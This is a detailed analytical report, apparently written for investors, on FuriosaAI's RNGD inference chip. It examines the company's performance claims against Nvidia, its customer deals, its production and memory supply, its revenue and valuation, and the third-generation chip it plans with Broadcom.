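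FuriosaAI's *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000* (2026), another version of the article with the same date, gives a ratio of 2.2 to 7.4 for speeds of 30 to 50 tokens a second instead of 20 to 40. At 50, the Nvidia card could serve very few users, so a modest difference in speed produced a large ratio. The company was right to advertise the lower range, but a buyer could get almost any ratio between 2 and 7 by choosing the speed.

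Later tests showed a smaller lead. In August, FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026) reported tests run with Lablup, a Korean company whose software manages AI hardware. RNGD achieved 1.3 to 1.5 times the throughput per watt of the Nvidia cards. With 256 simultaneous requests it reached 95% of their throughput, and it drew 30 to 44% less power across the test. The power figures used in April imply 55% less. Part of the twofold lead therefore seems to come from comparing the servers' maximum power instead of the power they draw in use. The April method has some justification because operators have to reserve the maximum when they fill a rack, but their electricity bills will depend on the power drawn in use, which the August tests measured.

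FuriosaAI's current product page still advertises "up to 2×", again with Qwen3-32B but with newer software on both sides. At 37 tokens a second per user, it shows a ratio of 1.66. The page uses 3 kilowatts for the RNGD server and 6.5 for the Nvidia one, which implies that RNGD produced about 77% as many tokens as its rival, card for card, at that speed.

FuriosaAI ran both cards with 8-bit numbers, but an owner of the Nvidia card might use Nvidia's 4-bit format instead. Jarvislabs, a cloud provider, found in *What NVFP4 Gets You on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* that Qwen3-32B ran about twice as fast in that format as with 16-bit numbers, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The gain over 8-bit numbers must be smaller, but it could eliminate much of the RNGD's 1.3x to 1.7x lead.

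The RTX PRO 6000 is also far from Nvidia's best on large models. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the card's cost at $0.19 per million tokens for a model with 397 billion weights, against $0.02 for the GB300 NVL72. These figures compare cost, not power use, and few RNGD customers would run such a model, but they show that how RNGD compares with Nvidia depends heavily on which Nvidia product is chosen.

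None of FuriosaAI's comparisons above comes from MLPerf, the industry benchmark it entered in 2019. A listing by the trade fair IFA Berlin attributes the range of 1.8 to 2 to "independent benchmarks", but the range matches FuriosaAI's own April test. Lablup is an outside company but hardly neutral, since it has built support for RNGD into its product. The most believable figure for RNGD's lead over a comparable Nvidia card is probably the 1.3 to 1.5 from that test, partly because a company has little reason to publish a lower number than the one it already advertises.

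### What LG has deployed since

LG adopted RNGD in July 2025, but Converge Digest's *LG AI Research Validates FuriosaAI’s Accelerator* (2025) noted that LG was not yet using the chip in production. The two companies planned to offer RNGD servers to LG's electronics, finance, telecoms and biotechnology businesses, and to use them to bring ChatEXAONE, LG's AI assistant for office work, to outside customers. This made LG a reseller as well as a buyer, so its managers had a commercial interest in praising the chip.

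Other LG companies followed. LG CNS, the group's IT services business, chose RNGD for a cloud service. LG U+, its mobile operator, worked with FuriosaAI to launch a "Sovereign AI Appliance", a ready-made system that combines a Korean model, software platform and chip, according to FuriosaAI's *RENEGADE 2026 Summit* (2026). Kwon's *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화* (2026) reported that RNGD was in commercial use at LG AI Research by September 2026. The Series D press release in October said more broadly that LG Group was running its EXAONE deployments on RNGD.

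RNGD is probably one of several ways LG serves its models. Woohyung Lim, the head of LG AI Research, has also praised the speed of LG's EXAONE and K-EXAONE models on the platform of FriendliAI, a company that runs models for others.

The adoption announcement gave neither the number of cards nor the price. FuriosaAI's revenue from all customers in 2025 was 5.74 billion won (about $4 million), according to *정수기부터 英 AI 인프라까지…K-팹리스, 실제 공급 늘린다* (Kwon, 2026). LG's purchases that year therefore cost at most about $4 million, or about half a percent of FuriosaAI's $735 million valuation. Any large purchase must have come after mass production began in January 2026.

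The deployment is still better evidence for investors than the trial was. A chip maker's engineers can spend months tuning software to run one model well, then struggle when the customer changes the model. LG has changed models several times since EXAONE 3.5, and according to FuriosaAI's product page, five EXAONE models run on RNGD. The largest has 236 billion weights and runs on four cards, which have 192 GB of memory in total. At one byte per weight it would need 236 GB, so FuriosaAI must have got it working in a more compressed format, which takes further software work.

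John Yetimoglu is the chief investment officer of Infinitum, the largest foreign investor in the Series D. He cited the production deployments at LG and Samsung SDS as a reason for his confidence in FuriosaAI. He did not mention performance per watt in his statement in the Design & Reuse press release.

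## Mass production, orders and revenue in 2026

Yetimoglu also praised FuriosaAI for taking an advanced chip from design to volume production, which he said few companies had managed. A chip that works well in samples can still fail as a product if too many units are faulty or the company can't buy enough memory. FuriosaAI reached volume production in January 2026, when it received its first 4,000 RNGD cards. It planned to make 20,000 that year and more than 40,000 in 2027.

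### From 4,000 cards to 40,000

TSMC makes RNGD's processor and SK hynix, a Korean memory manufacturer, supplies the HBM, according to The Next Web's *South Korea's FuriosaAI brings its Nvidia-challenger chips to Europe*. ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, builds the finished chips into cards (Digital Today's *FuriosaAI begins mass production of second generation AI chip RNGD*). Paik gave ASUS much of the credit for turning the silicon into a complex card that could be mass-produced (권, 2026, *퓨리오사AI "에이수스와 NPU 카드 넘어 AI 인프라로 협력 확대"*). ASUS had already worked with FuriosaAI on its first chip.

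On 27 January, FuriosaAI's *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026) announced that the company had received the first 4,000 units from TSMC and ASUS. A headline on a reprint of the announcement described them as "shipped", but they had gone from the manufacturers to FuriosaAI, so the figure does not show how many reached customers.

A month later, KoreaTechDesk reported output of about 1,000 chips a month and plans to reach 2,000 to 3,000 a month by the end of the year. These rates are consistent with the annual target of 20,000. If output rose in equal steps from 1,000 in February to 2,000 in December, those eleven months would yield 16,500 chips, and adding the first 4,000 would give a total of 20,500. With 3,000 in December, the total would be 26,000. In late October, FuriosaAI still expected to reach its target.

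FuriosaAI's production plan for 2027 became public in July, when *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전* (이, 2026) reported a target of 40,000 to 50,000 cards and attributed the increase to growing demand. By October the company was promising "over 40,000", the bottom of that range. Making 40,000 cards a year takes about 3,300 a month. If FuriosaAI reaches 3,000 a month in December 2026, it will need to raise monthly output by about a tenth, or by about two thirds if it reaches only 2,000.

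At a briefing in September, FuriosaAI product manager Yoon Ji-hoon gave a much higher production figure of 100,000 cards a month, according to 권 (2026), in *[AI프리즘] 에퀴닉스·퓨리오사AI, 유럽 소버린 AI 노린다*. That would be 1.2 million a year, or 60 times the 2026 target. It was almost certainly a slip or a misquotation, since FuriosaAI repeated the lower figures six weeks later.

### The HBM shortage and "secured" capacity

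Each RNGD card carries two stacks of HBM, so 20,000 cards need 40,000 stacks and 40,000 cards need 80,000. In September 2026, *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?* (전, 2026) cited an industry source who said that HBM had all but vanished from the market and that even large companies struggled to get it. The source was questioning how FuriosaAI would get enough HBM for its next chip, which needs far more memory, but RNGD depends on the same few manufacturers. Dina noted that one of them, Micron, expects the memory shortage to worsen into 2028.

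A memory shortage can raise a chip maker's costs and limit how many chips it can sell, and the lost sales are usually more serious. Suppose an RNGD card sells for $10,000 and its memory costs $1,000 (both figures are invented). If the price of memory doubles, FuriosaAI loses $1,000 a card, or $40 million on 40,000 cards. If it can get only half the memory it needs, it loses 20,000 sales worth $200 million, and it may already have paid TSMC for the processors. A guaranteed supply of memory is therefore valuable to FuriosaAI even at a high price.

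FuriosaAI says it has secured the memory and factory capacity for its 2027 plan. That could mean it has signed contracts with fixed quantities and deposits, or holds reservations that lapse unless it confirms them. It could also mean only that suppliers have included its forecast in their planning, and they might cut its allocation if a larger buyer wants more. FuriosaAI hasn't published the terms, so it would be unwise to value the claim as a binding contract.

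There are some reasons to believe the claim, though. FuriosaAI has taken delivery of thousands of cards, and in July it publicly named TSMC and SK hynix as partners (FuriosaAI, 2026). The quantity is also small by industry standards. Nvidia's B300 uses eight stacks per GPU, so 80,000 stacks would supply only about 10,000 GPUs. RNGD also uses HBM3, an older generation that the largest buyers have mostly stopped buying.

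Relying on older memory also carries a risk, since manufacturers may prefer to convert their production lines to newer types that earn more. FuriosaAI planned to adopt newer memory itself. KoreaTechDesk described two successors to RNGD that use HBM3E, the memory generation in Nvidia's B300. Renegade+ would have about 72 GB, and Renegade+ Max, a two-chip card due in the second half of 2026, would have about 144 GB. The added memory would make RNGD more useful for large models but would put FuriosaAI in direct competition with Nvidia for supply. A two-chip card also uses twice as much silicon and memory as a single-chip card, so the same supplies would produce fewer cards.

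Under a binding contract, FuriosaAI would have to pay for the memory even if it couldn't sell the cards. This risk is fairly small while memory is scarce, since the supplier could easily find another buyer. It would grow if the shortage ended while demand for RNGD was below expectations.

Production also ties up cash, because a chip company typically pays its suppliers months before its customers pay for the cards. At an assumed cost of $5,000 a card, the 2026 plan would require $100 million, four fifths of what FuriosaAI raised in its bridge round, and the 2027 plan would require $200 million. Suppliers are also more willing to reserve capacity for a customer with cash. Series D investors were therefore paying partly for growth that depended on their investment.

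### Which deals are sales

The many partnerships FuriosaAI announced in 2026 range from services already in use to statements of intent. The table leaves out LG, which was also using RNGD in commercial service by September.

| Customer or partner | Date | What was agreed or done | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate of an unnamed Korean conglomerate | January 2026 | Purchase of RNGD, size unknown | Firm order |
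| SysOne | By February 2026 | Distribution to Korean public bodies | Supply agreement |
| Samsung SDS | July 2026 | Cloud service running on RNGD | Live service |
| Equinix data centre, Lisbon | July 2026 | Servers for European companies to test | Trial |
| I/ONX and Velox, Stockholm | August 2026 | 1,800 cards, then more than 7,000 | Planned deployment under a framework |
| Acryl | August 2026 | Korean AI models combined with Korean chips | Memorandum |
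| ASUS | September 2026 | Cards now, servers and racks later | Manufacturing partnership |
| Upstage | By September 2026 | AI summaries for searches on Daum | Live service |

#### Samsung SDS and Upstage

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, launched its RNGD subscription service on 20 July. Samsung SDS said companies and public bodies can rent the cards through the Samsung Cloud Platform instead of buying hardware. FuriosaAI had told its partners in the spring that the service would start in July.

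The launch is good evidence that RNGD works reliably, since a large cloud company is unlikely to sell access to a chip that keeps failing. It is weaker evidence of demand, because Samsung SDS can start such a service with a modest number of cards and order more only if customers rent them. Samsung SDS also has plenty of other hardware to offer. When the Korean government chose it to supply computing to AI researchers, it provided clusters of Nvidia's B300 and H100 GPUs.

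Upstage, a Korean start-up that develops its own language models, signed a memorandum with FuriosaAI on 25 June 2025 to optimise its models for FuriosaAI's chips, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage, FuriosaAI team up to launch Korea-developed NPU-powered generative AI* (2025). By early September 2026, Paik was describing Upstage as a user of RNGD. In October, 전 identified the application as AI summaries of search results on Daum, a Korean web portal.

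Upstage may be the most informative Korean customer, because search summaries have to appear quickly and at all hours, and a start-up has less room than a conglomerate to pay extra for a domestic supplier. Its deal took up to 14 months to go from memorandum to working service, which gives a rough idea of the time needed when an agreement goes well. Acryl, a Korean AI infrastructure company, announced an agreement with FuriosaAI on 3 August 2026 (Edaily's *아크릴, 퓨리오사AI와 '한국형 AI 풀스택' 구축 나선다* (2026)). At the same pace, that agreement would produce little revenue before the second half of 2027.

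The firm order is the hardest to assess. Digital Today reported that an affiliate of a Korean conglomerate had ordered RNGD in early January, but did not name the buyer or give the number of cards. The buyer might well be one of the LG or Samsung companies counted above.

#### Stockholm

The Swedish project is FuriosaAI's largest foreign deal. In the Korean press, FuriosaAI said that it "will supply" more than 8,800 RNGD cards to a new data centre in Stockholm. FuriosaAI (2026) wrote more cautiously in its English announcement that I/ONX, an American company that will assemble the computing systems, "plans to deploy" 1,800 cards in the first phase and more than 7,000 in later phases.

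The English wording is probably closer to the legal position. Velox, the developer, had only recently broken ground, and the partners still had to complete technical validation, software integration and supply planning. The first 2 megawatts of capacity should open in early 2027 and another 8 later that year, out of a planned total of 15. FuriosaAI might deliver some of the first 1,800 cards late in 2026, but most of any revenue will come in 2027 or later.

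RNGD would also be a minority of the equipment. At 3 kilowatts for each eight-card server, 8,800 cards would need 3.3 megawatts, or 22% of the planned total. I/ONX's platform combines RNGD with GPUs, which will presumably use much of the rest. The mix makes the project less risky for Velox, which can still rent out the GPUs if customers don't want RNGD, but it also makes it easier for I/ONX to cut the number of RNGD cards in later phases.

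#### Lisbon and ASUS

FuriosaAI announced on 7 July that it was installing servers at a Lisbon data centre owned by Equinix, an American company that rents out space in such centres. The September briefing gave more details about the same deal. Yoon said FuriosaAI needed the space to run trials with European customers. FuriosaAI is Equinix's tenant, so for now the Lisbon site generates expenses but no sales.

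Yoon also described how a trial might lead to revenue. After a successful test, FuriosaAI would run part of the service on its own servers, then introduce it to cloud companies or expand it directly. It planned to repeat the process in the Americas and South-East Asia. KoreaTechDesk had reported in February that FuriosaAI was building similar reference sites in Korea, the United States and Malaysia, so some of the cards produced in 2026 must have gone to its own test sites rather than to buyers.

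The plans with ASUS are more ambitious. In the September interview, Paik and Paul Ju, a senior vice president at ASUS, talked of moving beyond cards to whole servers and racks, and eventually to AI infrastructure of hundreds of megawatts or several gigawatts. All 40,000 cards planned for 2027 would fill 5,000 servers and draw about 15 megawatts. At that rate, supplying a single 100-megawatt site would take almost seven years of production. ASUS's factories and sales network are an advantage for a small company, but the gigawatt-scale infrastructure is an aspiration, and no one has ordered it.

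Most of these announcements came too late to influence the Series D share price, which FuriosaAI had set by 23 June. Investors knew by then of the 20,000-card target and the planned Samsung SDS service, but the Stockholm project became public only in August. That project could still have helped FuriosaAI find enough buyers at the agreed price.

### Revenue and losses

FuriosaAI had sales of only $2.3 million (about 3 billion won) in 2024 and $4 million (5.74 billion won) in 2025. Both years came before mass production, so the figures reflect sales of Warboy and early RNGD units more than the business investors were investing in. The reported net loss for 2024 was $109 million, though some of that may be a non-cash charge.

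In June 2026 Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, told Financial News that FuriosaAI's revenue was still modest and its losses continued. This is slightly surprising given the production figures. By the end of May, the company should have received at least 8,000 cards, counting the first 4,000 and about 1,000 in each of the next four months. Selling them all at an assumed $10,000 each would have brought in $80 million, 20 times the revenue for all of 2025.

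Tae may simply have been looking at the 2025 accounts, the latest full-year figures. Or most of the cards may still have been in stock, in test sites or with customers who hadn't yet paid. The dates of the deals at least partly support the second explanation. The Samsung SDS service started only in July, and in the middle of that month 이 still said that LG and Samsung SDS had finished their tests and were about to put RNGD into service.

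FuriosaAI has given its 2026 targets in cards rather than won. Its plans to list on the stock market suggest that it does not expect strong earnings soon. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* that three Korean AI chip start-ups, FuriosaAI, Rebellions and DeepX, had decided to raise private money before listing, hoping that production and new customers would improve their results and raise their valuations. KoreaTechDesk reported that FuriosaAI would probably list in 2027 or 2028.

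Good sales of RNGD might not end the losses either. 이 reported that FuriosaAI was planning long-term research spending on the order of a trillion won (about $760 million at October's exchange rate), most of it for the next chip. Even if RNGD earned $5,000 a card after production costs, selling 40,000 cards a year would bring in $200 million annually and take almost four years to cover that spending.

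### The valuation compared with possible sales

Investors often compare young companies by dividing valuation by annual revenue, because there are no profits to compare. FuriosaAI's Series D valuation of 3.8 trillion won was about 660 times its 2025 revenue, roughly double the ratio in the bridge round. Ratios this high show that the price depends on future sales, but they are of almost no use in judging whether it is reasonable.

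The table gives rough estimates of those sales based on the production plan. FuriosaAI has announced how many cards it intends to make but not their price, so the table uses three assumed prices. The estimates also assume that FuriosaAI sells every card at full price in the year it is made and earns nothing from servers, software or services.

| Assumed price per card | Revenue from 20,000 cards | $2.9 billion divided by revenue | Revenue from 40,000 cards | $2.9 billion divided by revenue |
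|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100 million | 29 | $200 million | 14.5 |
| $10,000 | $200 million | 14.5 | $400 million | 7.3 |
| $15,000 | $300 million | 9.7 | $600 million | 4.8 |

At the middle price, investors valued FuriosaAI at about 7 times the revenue it could earn in 2027 if everything went to plan. The pre-money valuation of $2.28 billion was 5.7 times that revenue. On these assumptions, the valuation doesn't look absurd for a company whose sales would have grown a hundredfold in two years.

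The assumption that FuriosaAI will sell every card matters more than the price. Production can exceed sales, and FuriosaAI had a clear reason to build stock in 2026 because TSMC and the memory makers need orders long in advance. If it sold only half of its 2027 production at $10,000 per card, revenue would be $200 million and the ratio of valuation to revenue would return to 14.5. The Stockholm project is the only deal in the table of customers with a published number of cards. If I/ONX took all 8,800 in 2027, which is optimistic, that would be 22% of the year's production, and FuriosaAI would have to sell the other 31,000 elsewhere.

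The price per card could also fall. KoreaTechDesk warned that FuriosaAI might have to offer discounts to win important customers. Paik estimated that RNGD was 1.3 to 2 times as cost-effective as GPUs such as Nvidia's H200. At the low end of that range, Nvidia could eliminate the advantage by cutting its price by about a quarter. FuriosaAI could lower its own price in response, but the high price of memory may limit how far it can go.

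### Korean groups, public programmes and foreign demand

Every named customer using RNGD in live service by October 2026 was Korean. Several of the other deals depend on the Korean state as a buyer. SysOne will distribute RNGD cards and servers to government institutions, and LG CNS signed a memorandum with FuriosaAI to develop AI services for the public sector (Digital Today's *LG CNS, FuriosaAI to introduce NPUs to agentic AI*). LG CNS and FuriosaAI also belong to the LG consortium that is developing a Korean foundation model.

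Dependence on such buyers weakens the case for the valuation in two ways. A government that wants a domestic chip industry may buy RNGD even when an Nvidia card would do the job better or more cheaply, so its orders are weak evidence that other customers will follow. The Korean market is also small compared with the American one, where the biggest cloud companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. KoreaTechDesk listed reliance on a few customers as a risk and considered sales to the largest American or Middle Eastern data centre operators uncertain.

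This concern applies less to the private customers. LG and Samsung SDS can buy Nvidia GPUs, and both use them. They had some incentive to support a Korean supplier, but they also spent months testing RNGD and risked their own services by adopting it. Start-ups also usually win their first customers near home, where their engineers can be on site when something breaks.

Foreign demand was at an earlier stage. Besides the Stockholm plan and the Lisbon trials, FuriosaAI set up a Singapore subsidiary in September to handle sales and technical support in Asia and the Pacific, according to Kwon. Yoon said that FuriosaAI chose Europe for its first foreign site because strict rules on data and AI there create demand for systems that organisations can run themselves. The Next Web also pointed to Europe's wish to rely less on American chips. Because Korean chips are also foreign to Europe, this preference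 is likely to help FuriosaAI less than the Korean government's preference for domestic chips does at home.

The first 1,800 cards for Stockholm will be a better test of RNGD than any of the Korean deals, because I/ONX and Velox have no obvious reason to favour a Korean supplier and will have GPUs running in the same building. At $10,000 a card, that first phase would bring in $18 million, more than four times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue but less than 1% of its Series D valuation.

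## The third-generation chip planned with Broadcom

The Series D money also pays for a chip aimed at far larger customers than those in Stockholm or Seoul. On 27 May 2026 FuriosaAI (2026) announced that it would develop its third-generation accelerator with Broadcom, an American company that makes networking chips and helps Google and others build their own AI chips. The accelerator is codenamed Stork, according to Korean reports. Samples should follow in the first half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026). FuriosaAI set the Series D share price about four weeks after the announcement, so investors knew of the partnership when they agreed to the price.

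### A chip with twelve memory stacks

Cho Young-jin, a FuriosaAI vice president, presented the chip's specifications at a design conference in September, as 전 reported. TSMC is to make it with its 2-nanometre process. RNGD uses the 5-nanometre process, according to Converge Digest. These names no longer match any physical dimension, but each new process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per operation.

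| | RNGD | Third generation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Memory | 48 GB | 576 GB | 12 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 terabytes a second | 48 terabytes a second | 32 times |
| 8-bit operations a second | 512 trillion | Probably about 16,000 trillion | 32 times |

For the last row, Cho gave a figure of 32 petaflops, or 32,000 trillion operations a second. 전 described this as 32 times RNGD's performance, but it is 62.5 times RNGD's 8-bit figure. Cho was most likely counting 4-bit operations, which chips can often perform twice as fast as 8-bit ones.

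Bandwidth and arithmetic would then grow by the same factor, so the new chip would keep RNGD's ratio between the two. With the extra memory, large models would need far fewer chips. Two of the new chips could hold the weights of DeepSeek R1, which need fourteen RNGD cards. About 480 GB would be left over, enough for the caches of some 480 users with long contexts.

To reach these figures, each memory stack has to hold 48 GB and deliver 4 terabytes a second, compared with 24 GB and 0.75 terabytes a second in RNGD. FuriosaAI's May announcement didn't specify whether the chip would use HBM4 or its successor, HBM4E, but Financial News reported HBM4E. In July, *Korean AI Startup, Furiosa AI, Is Doubling Its Chip Production* (Mujtaba, 2026) counted the same twelve stacks in a company image but assumed 36 GB for each, or 432 GB in total. Stacks of that size would give the chip a quarter less memory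 than planned.

The processor consists of two dies (pieces of silicon) of nearly 850 square millimetres each, plus smaller ones for input and output. A lithography machine can't print a die much larger than that in one exposure, so using more silicon requires joining several dies in one package. Cho said the result would be about eight times the physical size of RNGD.

### What Broadcom does and what FuriosaAI keeps

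The two companies haven't published their contract, but the announcements and press reports allow a fairly good reconstruction of who does what.

| Stage | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decide how data moves between memory and arithmetic units | FuriosaAI |
| Logic design | Describe the circuits in code and simulate them | FuriosaAI |
| Standard components | Supply ready-made circuits for Ethernet and for PCIe, the link between a chip and its server | Broadcom |
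| Physical design | Turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires | Probably Broadcom |
| Manufacture | Make the dies | TSMC |
| Packaging | Join the dies and memory stacks, then test them | Broadcom, probably with contractors |
| Rack network | Supply switches that connect many chips | Broadcom |
| Software | Translate AI models into instructions for the chip | FuriosaAI |

Physical design is the least certain entry. 전 calls Broadcom's work a "turnkey" service, which usually means the customer supplies a logic design and receives finished, tested chips. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It designs its own processor, and Broadcom develops and deploys it, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*.

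Experience matters a lot in packaging. If each memory stack has a 99% chance of being attached without a fault, 98% of packages with two stacks will work, but only 89% of those with twelve. In a twelve-stack package, each faulty attachment may waste the other eleven stacks and two very expensive dies.

Broadcom's networking addresses RNGD's main weakness, the slow links between cards. Many of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. The sub-networks sit on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other at short notice. FuriosaAI says it is designing the new platform for this kind of traffic. Nvidia handles it with NVLink, its proprietary connection. As an alternative, 이 reported, FuriosaAI would build Broadcom's Ethernet links into the chip. Ethernet is an open standard, so data centre operators can buy compatible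 equipment from several suppliers.

The network also makes scheduling harder for FuriosaAI. RNGD's compiler plans every step in advance, but delays in a network shared by hundreds of chips are hard to predict, so the company will probably have to change how its software schedules tasks, not just scale it up.

FuriosaAI is Broadcom's paying customer, so the partnership doesn't show that Broadcom endorses its technology. Industry sources cited by TrendForce said Broadcom charged premium prices for its turnkey service despite limited technical advantages over competitors. Some large customers left because of the cost, and Broadcom turned to chip start-ups for new business. The partnership makes FuriosaAI's chip more likely to work and arrive on time, but competitors can buy the same help, and its rivals Rebellions and DeepX were reportedly considering similar deals.

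### Paying for a chip that earns nothing until 2028

ZDNet Korea, citing industry estimates, put the contract in the "200 billion won range", according to TrendForce. In Korean, this normally means from 200 billion to just under 300 billion won, or about $140 million to $200 million at July's exchange rate. Financial News reported "more than 200 billion won" and described the deal as cooperation on mass production.

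Even 200 billion won is more than FuriosaAI raised in its bridge round. It is about 35 times the company's 2025 revenue and a quarter of the Series D. The money probably covers development and little production. If all of it were spent on finished chips at an assumed cost of $20,000 each, it would buy only 7,000 to 10,000.

Most of the costs of a new chip come before the first sale:

- Engineers need licences for design software throughout the project, and a 2-nanometre layout takes a large team a long time to complete and check.
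- Suppliers of ready-made circuits, such as memory and network interfaces, usually charge a fee when the designer adopts them, whether or not the chip ever sells.
- The designer often makes small test chips first, to check that the riskiest circuits work in the new process.
- TSMC needs a set of masks, the stencils that it uses to print each layer of the chip. A serious error in the first samples means new masks for the affected layers and several more months of waiting.
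- Memory makers want commitments long before delivery. A first batch of 10,000 chips would need 120,000 stacks, which at an assumed $1,000 each would cost $120 million, almost as much as the low estimate for the Broadcom contract.

The chip's total cost is likely to be well above the Broadcom contract, because FuriosaAI plans to spend much of its research budget of roughly 1 trillion won on it. That budget includes money from the National Growth Fund, according to 이. The Series D raised 820 billion won, and 전 reported in October that the company would spend it mainly on RNGD's supply chain and software. FuriosaAI will therefore probably need more money before the new chip brings in revenue, most likely from its planned stock market listing. If it sells new shares, the Series D investors will own a smaller share of the company, and so of the chip's eventual value.

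FuriosaAI aims to start commercial sales in 2028, but its record with RNGD suggests 2029. LG received its first RNGD samples in autumn 2024, and the first volume deliveries came about 15 months later, in January 2026. If samples of the new chip arrive in the first half of 2028, the same gap would put volume deliveries between spring and autumn 2029. This assumes the samples arrive on time, and RNGD may have been about two years late. Broadcom's experience should help, but the new chip is much harder to build.

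### Whether FuriosaAI can get the memory

Unlike RNGD, the new chip needs the same advanced memory as the biggest buyers' chips, and needs it in the year when the shortage may be worst. When asked how a start-up would get twelve stacks per chip, a FuriosaAI official told 전 that the problem would solve itself once the company launched the chip with competitive hardware and software. This is rather circular, since the company can't launch the chip without the memory.

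People in the industry told 전 that FuriosaAI had accepted the high price of the turnkey service partly to benefit from Broadcom's buying power. Two months after FuriosaAI and Broadcom began their partnership, Broadcom and Samsung Electronics signed a memorandum on more than $200 billion of business up to 2030, including HBM for Broadcom's next AI accelerators, according to *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026). JP Morgan estimated that memory would make up 90 to 95% of Broadcom's purchases from Samsung, according to *브로드컴 AI 매출 1160억달러 전망…삼성전자 HBM·파운드리 '기회'* (박, 2026).

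But a memorandum is not a firm order, and Broadcom has much bigger customers. The bank Citi expected Google and language-model companies to provide $90.3 billion of Broadcom's $116 billion in AI revenue in fiscal 2027. If memory ran short, Broadcom would have a strong commercial reason to supply them before a company with a $140 million contract.

### A larger market with fewer open doors

RNGD suits smaller models and ordinary air-cooled buildings, but FuriosaAI is designing the third generation for "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. In *FuriosaAI scales inference beyond chips*, Peddie describes this as a move from stand-alone accelerators to full-scale inference infrastructure.

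The new chip is unlikely to keep RNGD's main selling point, which is that it fits into data centres where Nvidia's best systems don't. If the new chip used as much energy per operation as RNGD, it would draw 32 times as much power, almost 6 kilowatts. Even if it were three times as efficient, it would draw about 1.9 kilowatts, and four chips would nearly fill the 8-kilowatt racks that FuriosaAI says most data centres have. These are rough guesses, but a chip of this size will probably need liquid cooling, and it would then compete directly with Nvidia's best systems.

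The third-generation chip would enter a large, fast-growing market. Broadcom forecast that its AI chip revenue would double from about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to *삼성전자, HBM·파운드리 협력 강조…AI ASIC 시장 겨냥* (박, 2026). Custom AI chips made up 73% of that revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. However, much of this spending is not available to FuriosaAI, because the buyers are paying Broadcom to help build their own chips. Google, for example, already has its own accelerator from Broadcom and is unlikely to need FuriosaAI's. FuriosaAI's best prospects are probably large cloud companies without a good chip of their own, or Korean and foreign governments that want big data centres less dependent on Nvidia.

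These buyers will have plenty of choice by 2028. AMD's MI455X, its 2026 rival to Nvidia's Rubin, offers 40 petaflops, according to *AMD Turns to Samsung for HBM4 Memory* (Zafar, 2026). That already exceeds the 32 petaflops FuriosaAI plans for 2028, although the two figures may count different operations. AMD and Nvidia will probably have newer products by then. FuriosaAI will have to compete on bandwidth, power efficiency and price.

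Qualcomm is pursuing the same advantage with a new kind of memory. *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company promises six times the bandwidth per watt of HBM. If it achieves even half of that, a design built around twelve HBM stacks could look dated soon after launch.

FuriosaAI has not announced a customer for the chip. LG signed up as a development partner for RNGD in June 2023, more than a year before the first samples. On the same timetable, a partner for the third-generation chip would sign up between autumn 2026 and spring 2027. A large cloud company in that role would be much stronger evidence of demand than the Broadcom contract.

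### What the plan could add to the price

Yetimoglu of Infinitum, an investor in FuriosaAI, expressed confidence in the Design & Reuse press release that the company would deliver its "ambitious Gen3 roadmap".

If the chip succeeds and brings in $1 billion a year by 2029, less than half a percent of Broadcom's forecast for 2028, and investors then value that business at five times its sales, it would be worth $5 billion. An investor who wants a return of 30% a year would pay about $2.3 billion for it in 2026 if success were certain. If development costs 600 billion won ($450 million), that would be equivalent to about $350 million in 2026, discounted at the same 30% a year.

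| Chance of success | Value in 2026 | Value after development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $230 million | −$120 million |
| 20% | $460 million | $110 million |
| 30% | $680 million | $340 million |
| 50% | $1.14 billion | $790 million |

The value of the existing shares rose by about $1.5 billion between the bridge round and the Series D. At a 30% chance of success, which seems generous for a chip with no announced customer, the plan would be worth about a fifth of that increase. It probably contributed less than that, because the bridge investors were already paying for early work on the same chip. At a 20% chance of success, a year's delay would wipe out the gain.

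Memory also limits potential sales. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $1 billion in sales would require about 33,000 chips and 400,000 memory stacks, five times the number of stacks FuriosaAI needs for its 2027 production of RNGD.

The calculation is too harsh in two respects. First, a failure need not cost the full $450 million, because FuriosaAI can stop if the test chips perform poorly, before it pays for production and most of the memory. Second, RNGD was unveiled in 2024 and will not sell forever. Without a successor, FuriosaAI would have only a few years of sales left, and investors would hardly pay $2.9 billion for those. The third generation may therefore matter more because it would give FuriosaAI something to sell in 2030 than because it might win over the largest data centres.

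## What investors paid for other AI chip makers

Investors in the Series D could also compare FuriosaAI with its rivals. Between July 2025 and October 2026, buyers paid or proposed prices for several other AI chip makers, and most of those prices rose steeply.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Money raised or paid | Revenue | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions (South Korea) | September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $250 million | 32 billion won ($22 million) in 2025 | Paid |
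| Groq (US) | December 2025 | None | $17 billion | Unknown | Paid for a licence and staff |
| SambaNova (US) | December 2025 | $1.6 billion including debt | None | Unknown | Reported takeover offer |
| Iluvatar CoreX (China) | January 2026 | Share price more than tripled by July | $475 million | $141 million in the first half of 2026 | Quoted on an exchange |
| Rebellions | March 2026 | 3.4 trillion won ($2.34 billion) | 640 billion won ($400 million) | As above | Paid |
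| Cerebras (US) | 14 May 2026 | $67 billion | $5.5 billion | $510 million in 2025 | Quoted on an exchange |
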